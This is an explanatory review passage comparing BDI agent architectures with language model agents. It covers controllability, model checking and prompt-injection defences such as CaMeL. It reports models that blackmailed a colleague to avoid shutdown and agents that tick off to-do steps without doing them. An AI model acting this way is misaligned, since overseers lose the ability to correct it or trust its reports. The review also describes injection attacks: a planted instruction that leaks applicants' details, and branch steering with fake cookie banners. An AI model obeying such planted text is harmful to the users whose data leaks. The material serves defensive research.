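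The closest evidence comes from Oota and colleagues, who found that having code run a fixed plan helped some models much more than others. How much an interpreter helps therefore probably depends on how well the model follows plans without one.

A direct test would compare two versions of an agent with the same model, tools and plan library. In one version, the interpreter would select and run the plans, and in the other, the model would read them in its prompt. The test would also need to measure tokens and time. Of the four existing studies, only ChatBDI includes detailed timings, and none compares running costs.

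### Conditions the programmer never foresaw

In some versions of the melting task, the stove was broken. NatBDI had no plan for this, and its fallback policy was too weak to find another source of heat. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a project proposal from the University of Manchester, suggests that an agent in this position could ask a person what to do and save the answer as a new plan.

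The Bologna agent would call its language model instead. But it does so only when no plan applies, and a plan can apply and still be unsuitable. Suppose the lift works but a notice reserves it for a fire drill. If the lift plan's only condition is that the lift works, the interpreter selects it without calling the model. The programmer would have to add a condition about notices, or have the model review every plan before the interpreter runs it, which would use up much of the time that a stored plan saves.

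An ordinary language model agent is more likely to avoid the lift, because it reads the notice along with everything else. It may still take the lift, as agents in the *AGENTABSTAIN* benchmark sometimes carried on despite evidence they had already seen.

### Whether hand-written knowledge returns

NatBDI makes plans easier to write by accepting restricted English, but someone still has to write them. Ichida and colleagues tested only two of ScienceWorld's 30 tasks because each task needs its own plans. With thirteen plans for melting things, based on known solutions, the agent earned two-thirds of the available points.

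The Bologna system requires less work from the programmer, who describes what the agent can perceive and do. The model then works out how to combine these abilities into plans. One description can serve many plans, and templates save the programmer from describing every belief separately. The programmer still has to decide in advance what the agent can perceive, and the experiment suggests that a model cannot safely invent what the programmer leaves out.

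The Utah agent needs no hand-written plans, but it gives up much of what the interpreter provided. Its model chooses the plan, judges whether the plan fits and often supplies the value that the code will check. If the model gets any of these wrong, the surrounding loop may execute the mistake as given.

The best argument for these designs is that people can read and change what the agent will do. NatBDI's owner can alter its behaviour in a known situation by editing a plan instead of retraining a model. Agiollo and Omicini also object to putting every decision inside one model, because developers then lose the separate concepts of belief, goal and intention that help them design and repair a system. However, *Contemporary Agent Technology* cites the engineering effort of connecting a symbolic program to a statistical model as a drawback, and ChatBDI's translation errors show how much can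 go wrong when the two are connected.

Hand-written plans are most likely to be worth writing for recurring work, such as deliveries in the same building, where people know the usual procedure and the agent can use each plan many times. Even 52 saved plans did not raise the score on GAIA, whose questions are varied.

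## Whether explicit intentions make agents easier to control

A BDI program could make a language model agent easier to control, because people can read and edit the intentions the program stores, even if it doesn't help the model complete more tasks. "Control" covers at least four properties, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The record predicts the next steps | Compare the stored plan with what the agent does |
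| Editing the record changes behaviour | Change the plan and see whether the actions change to match |
| A stop or change of goal takes effect | Give the order during a run and count the actions that still serve the old goal |
| People can check the agent before deployment | Try to prove that it will never take a forbidden action |

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if an agent writes an accurate forecast of its actions for the user but never reads it again, the user can predict the agent's next steps from the forecast but can't change them by editing it.

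### Proving and testing in BDI programs

A BDI interpreter executes its stored intentions, so people can read those intentions to predict the agent's next steps and edit them to change those steps. Finding out what the agent would do in situations it has not yet encountered takes more work.

One method is model checking, which explores every state a program can reach and tests whether a property holds in all of them. In *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages* (2012), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues presented a checker for BDI programs. Since these programs store beliefs, goals and intentions as separate data, the properties can refer to them directly. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues applied the approach to an agent for controlling an unmanned aircraft. They proved that the agent followed a few of the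 UK's Rules of the Air, such as turning right to avoid an aircraft approaching head-on.

The AgentSpeak library for the delivery robot shows what such a check can find. Suppose the robot's owner wants to prove that it drives up the ramp only when it believes the ramp is open:

```
always [ next action is drive_up(ramp) → BEL(ramp_open) ]
```

The robot can violate this property, even though `by_ramp` is the only plan with that action and has `ramp_open` as its context. AgentSpeak checks the context only when it selects the plan, so a model checker would find a run in which the robot selects `by_ramp`, sees the gate close while driving to the ramp, and drives up anyway. The owner could make the climb a subgoal with its own plan, which also has `ramp_open` as its context. The interpreter would then check the belief again just before the climb, and the property would hold.

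Even then, the proof covers only what the robot believes. If the camera misreads the gate, the robot can satisfy the property and still hit the gate.

Ordinary testing cannot cover every case. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the ways a BDI program can run if any action may fail and the interpreter then tries another plan. Suppose a goal has two plans, each of which can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways. Then

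```
ways to achieve the goal = 2 × s × (1 + f)
ways to fail             = 2 × f²
```

The agent can start with either plan, which gives the factor of 2. It achieves the goal if that plan works or, if it fails, the other one works. When each plan is a single action, *s* and *f* are both 1, so there are 4 successful runs and 2 failed ones, or 6 in total. The next row of the table is for a goal whose plans each contain two subgoals of this kind, with an action before, between and after them. The last row adds one more level in the same way.

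| Levels | Goals | Plans | Possible runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2,946 |
| 3 | 21 | 42 | About 25 trillion |

A tester who tried a million runs a second would need about nine months for the three-level program. Most of the growth comes from recovery after failures. If no action could fail, the same program would have only 128 possible runs. Model checking can do better than testing because many runs pass through the same states, and the checker has to explore each state only once. However, the number of states also grows quickly with the size of the program.

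### Records with and without authority

Many language model agents also keep a record of what they intend to do. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) offers a scale for judging how much such a record controls. The paper compares ten older designs, including BDI, with about fifty language model systems available by July 2026, and rates how fully the newer systems have adopted each older mechanism. The right-hand column applies the scale's levels to intentions.

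| Level | What the system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea | A prompt that tells the model to stay committed |
| D1 | A function the agent can call | A tool for saving a plan |
| D2 | Explicit stored state | A record of the current intention |
| D3 | A trigger that carries out the change | Code that removes an impossible intention and blocks its remaining steps |
| D4 | A rule that changes with experience | Code that learns from earlier runs when to do this |

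A to-do list usually reaches only D2. *CP-Agent* (2025) describes an agent for constraint problems that can write a to-do list but has no tool for reading it, because earlier updates to the list stay in the context. Unless code compares the next action with the list, the model can skip a step or tick it off without doing it. Fan and Lan argue that systems stuck at D2 often represent their state well enough but give it no authority.

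A system can reach D3 with a badly chosen trigger. The University of Utah's BDI agent, for example, has a D3 rating even though its checks could accept a wrong value, as in the marathon question. The ratings are provisional because nobody has yet repeated them independently.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends a design called guarded execution, which would meet the D3 standard. Once the system adopts an intention, it carries out the steps until something triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or a risk above a set limit. In the chapter's example, an agent managing a fleet of electric vehicles receives a warning that one is overheating. A language model suggests a cause and a response. Other components check the proposed tool calls and simulate the result, and a supervisor can then authorise a reversible cut in power. If any check fails, the system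 does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person.

Fan and Lan propose a similar division of labour:

```
proposal = model(workspace, intention, current failure)
action   = governor(stored state, proposal)
```

The stored intention would include the goal, the reason for it, the plan, the conditions for continuing and the triggers for reconsidering. The governor would decide whether to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon the intention. None of the systems reviewed in the paper had the complete set in a form that would work across applications. The paper does not test the proposal, and it lists ways the proposal could fail, including keeping outdated commitments, switching back and forth, and stopping too early.

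### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Computer security researchers have built agents whose plans have this kind of authority. They want to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads.

CaMeL, developed at Google DeepMind, uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program containing every tool call the task may need. An interpreter runs the program. When a step involves untrusted text, such as finding an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that cannot call tools, and stores the answer in a variable. The text can affect the variable's value and determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a tool call. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from, so it can block a call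 that would send private data to the wrong person.

The program does the job of a BDI agent's intention stack, because the interpreter takes the next action from it. The plan is fixed for the run, apart from branches the planner wrote in advance.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether this protection still works when agents delegate work to one another. In one trial, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their programs. But the agent in charge included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to a third agent responsible for sending messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request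 as trusted and wrote a program that sent the email.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, out of 949 for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
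| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that an enforced plan keeps outsiders from redirecting an agent, at least for the two models that were easy to redirect without one. But on a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

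### When the fixed plan no longer fits

An agent with a fixed plan resembles the bold Tileworld agent that keeps walking towards a hole after it has vanished. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an online service that has changed its interface. The agent should read the new documentation and call the service differently, but under strict isolation it may repeat the same failed call and never finish. Fixed plans are also a problem in debugging, because each fix determines the next error and nobody can plan for every error in advance.

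The usual benchmarks contain few tasks of this kind. According to *Trident* (2026), only 20 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, depend on data that the agent reads during the run. A system that never replans can therefore do well on AgentDojo. *Trident* introduces a harder benchmark in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content, and that content also contains the attacks.

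A planner can prepare for surprises by writing more branches into its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Before acting, the program uses a vision model to check whether a predicted condition holds, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, then follows the matching branch. The agents retained up to 57 percent of the performance of the best unrestricted models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The restriction improved the performance of small open models by up to 19 percent, so these models seem to have benefited from planning the whole task first.

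Attackers can also exploit the plan's branches, a technique Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie banner so that the vision model classifies it as one and the agent clicks on it. The agent still follows its plan, but the attacker has chosen which branch it takes. A BDI agent with a false belief can go wrong in the same way.

Other designs let the plan change under supervision. *IPIGuard* (2025) has the agent plan its tool calls as a graph of dependencies, then allows some new calls during the run, such as those that look up missing information. This resembles Bratman and colleagues' filter with an override and has a similar difficulty, since a stricter rule blocks useful calls and a looser one lets in harmful ones.

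Counting lost tasks may also overstate the practical drawback of such protection. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent without it needs a person to approve its risky actions. They measured the share of consequential actions that an agent can safely take without approval, and built an agent that plans to avoid unnecessary requests. It needed less approval than the system it was based on and completed at least as many tasks. But each request gives a person a chance to stop the agent, so fewer requests are an advantage only if the security rules cover everything the person would have objected to.

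### Reading the record and editing it

Oota and colleagues found that a plan the model only reads predicts the next steps poorly. With CaMeL, the agent can take only the steps in its program, but a reader still has to work out which of them it will take. Foerster and colleagues found that programs averaged 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo, and 213 lines and about 40 branches for computer use, where roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks that did not run.

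Editing a CaMeL program changes what the interpreter runs, but editing text that a model reads has less certain effects. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a scenario where each sometimes blackmailed a colleague to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, and let the model continue. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail.

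Macar and colleagues also measured which of the model's own sentences mattered by regenerating the reasoning until a given idea no longer appeared. Removing statements about self-preservation made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan made more difference, but these were harder to remove because the model tended to write them again. A plan in the reasoning can therefore influence the outcome even though an operator may not be able to change it by inserting a sentence.

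After an agent had finished reasoning, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) edited what the agent had written about whether a file was locked. With two small Qwen models, the edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one of the task pairs. In one case, the edited text listed a file as unlocked but still contained the model's later note not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone. In a BDI program, changing the belief would change which plans apply the next time the interpreter selects one.

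Okcu and colleagues had more success with a single added sentence, perhaps because their model had to answer right after it. Macar and colleagues' models could go on to reject the addition, and the agents in *Computation, Not Memory* still had their old conclusions in their context. An operator who edits a plan in the context should therefore also remove any later text that depends on the old version.

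These studies edited a model's reasoning, but a separate plan or record may influence its actions more. In Wei and colleagues' test, for example, Gemma carried out far fewer released promises when its record marked them as released. An interpreter that removed released promises would have carried out none.

### Stopping or changing the goal

There is less evidence about stopping agents. In Munirathinam's test, code in the harness stopped agents more reliably than a message did, which suggests that stopping an agent reliably requires control over its loop. But a harness can have that control without storing any intentions.

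Stored intentions should matter more when an operator wants to cancel one goal and keep another, because the agent has to identify which steps serve which goal. CaMeL's program lists the remaining tool calls, and its interpreter tracks which values each call uses. That could help the agent find the steps to drop, but the program does not record why the user wanted each call. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks and completed tasks, so their results do not show how well such an agent handles a request that changes halfway through.

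A change of goal could also take effect more slowly than in an ordinary agent. A model that reads the whole conversation before each action can respond to a new message at its next step. An interpreter running a fixed program needs a rule for interrupting the program, and the planner then has to write a new program that accounts for what the agent has already done.

Separating instructions from data helps establish who may order an agent to stop. In a system like CaMeL, a notice planted in a tool's output cannot halt the program, so an order to stop has to come through a channel the designer trusts.

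### Checking a plan before it runs

A model checker can verify little about an ordinary language model agent, because the agent's next action depends on text it has not read yet. A fixed plan avoids this problem. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks each CaMeL program before the interpreter calls any tool.

Their examples include two rules for an agent in a security operations centre:

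```
AG( isolated(host) → approved(host) )
AG( open(ticket)   → AF closed(ticket) )
```

Isolating a host means cutting a computer off from the network. AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "at some later point on every path". The rules require that the agent never isolates a host without approval and that it eventually closes every ticket. "Every path" is the same idea as Rao and Georgeff's "inevitable". Rules like the one about tickets are hard to express in CaMeL itself, which checks one tool call at a time.

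CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states and transitions, and labels each value with its source. A model checker looks for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the system describes the path to the planner, which rewrites the program. This repeats until the program passes or the planner runs out of attempts. One short example program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. Under a rule that messages may go only to trusted recipients, this program fails the check before it reads any messages.

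The check has to allow for any number of repetitions of a loop, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It leaves rules that depend on actual values for CaMeL to check during the run. When a language model translates the user's request into a rule, it can get the rule wrong, and the checker will then prove that the plan follows a rule the user didn't intend.

Webster and colleagues checked an aircraft agent once, for every situation its program allowed. CaMeLoT has to check a new plan for each request. It cannot prove before deployment that the planner will write a useful plan. It guarantees only that a plan that breaks a stated rule will not run, which may be enough for rules about money or access.

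### Adding a plan file or a to-do tool

Most developers give their agents a plan file or a to-do list but don't enforce it. Several trials have measured whether this helps agents complete tasks. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* switched a planning tool, along with its instructions and reminders, on and off for four models. These are the results on 500 software bugs.

| Model | Success without planning | Success with planning | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
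|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Planning clearly improved the success rate of only the weakest model, and the other differences in success could be due to chance. Nemotron-3 30B ended 68.6 percent of its runs before editing any file without planning, compared with 27.8 percent with planning. For the two strongest models, planning cut costs by about 30 percent, mostly because they made fewer checks after editing. The list therefore affected when agents stopped, as a commitment strategy is meant to, even though no code enforced it.

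Other trials had mixed results. In *CP-Agent*, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on hard problems in 45 of 60 runs with a to-do tool and 52 of 60 without it, a difference that could be chance. The tool also nearly tripled its token use on easy problems. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave an existing coding agent a layer that manages the state of the task, and the agent's success on long computer tasks rose from 51.8 to 80.7 percent with the same model. The two results are compatible because this layer does more than keep a list.

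*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested files that describe a software project to the agent. Across 288 runs on 17 tasks, the files made no measurable difference to whether the agent's code was correct. But in the one project whose file warned that the full test suite was resource-intensive, agents ran it less often. A trial that measures only success can therefore miss an effect on control.

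Developers also save agents' plans alongside their code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that these plans mostly list the steps, the files to change and the tests to run. It calls for research into whether they affect how quickly developers accept changes and how often developers undo them.

None of these measures would show whether a plan file makes an agent easier to control. Researchers could test this by changing one step of the file halfway through a run and counting how often the agent's later actions follow the change. Repeating the test with a harness that executes the file would show how much control comes from enforcement.

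### The dispute over neglected research

Some researchers from the older tradition think the builders of language model agents are ignoring established answers. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) describe traditional agents as controllable but limited, and language model agents as flexible but liable to do unexpected and harmful things. For instance, such an agent asked to arrange a meeting with someone who is busy might book a different person who is free. They recommend starting with a traditional agent that hands parts of its work to a language model and checks the results. They also concede that their research community failed to communicate what it had learned.

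In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that the fashionable terms in his title mostly rename intelligent agents and multi-agent systems, and that developers risk rebuilding what already exists. He points to decades of work on architectures, negotiation and communication, including 1990s standards for messages between agents.

The security results support Dignum and Dignum's main claim that explicit structure can make an agent easier to control. CaMeL prevents attacks but leaves more tasks unfinished, which fits their view that an unwanted action can be worse than no action. Their claim that BDI agents are verifiable needs qualifying, because Winikoff and Cranefield's counts show how hard such programs are to test, and a proof about a plan library no longer holds if a language model can add plans to it.

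The evidence for Botti's charge is mixed. CaMeL closely resembles a BDI interpreter, but its designers drew on other old research, from the 1970s and 1980s, on tracking information and permissions in computer systems. Fan and Lan likewise conclude that many modern mechanisms were invented independently of the older ones they resemble. Builders can evidently arrive at an enforced plan without reading about BDI agents. BDI research may be more useful for the question they now face, which is when an agent should depart from a fixed plan.

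The opposing view is that better models will make such structure unnecessary. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform systems with researchers' own knowledge built in. If that also holds for agents, hand-built planners and interpreters will help at first but later limit what agents can do.

The planning tool trials fit this view, since the tool raised the weakest model's success but not that of the stronger ones. The attacks on GPT-5.5 also fit it, since they all failed even without CaMeL. But with no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent, or about four in every thousand attempts. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that the attacks in their benchmark were not the strongest available, and that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against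 every leading model tested.

Sutton's argument is about performance, and better performance doesn't guarantee that a model won't use a certain tool. Better models also lose less performance when that guarantee is enforced. In the tests on professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the scores of the two strongest models by fewer percentage points than those of the others, probably because the strongest models were better at writing a complete plan in advance.
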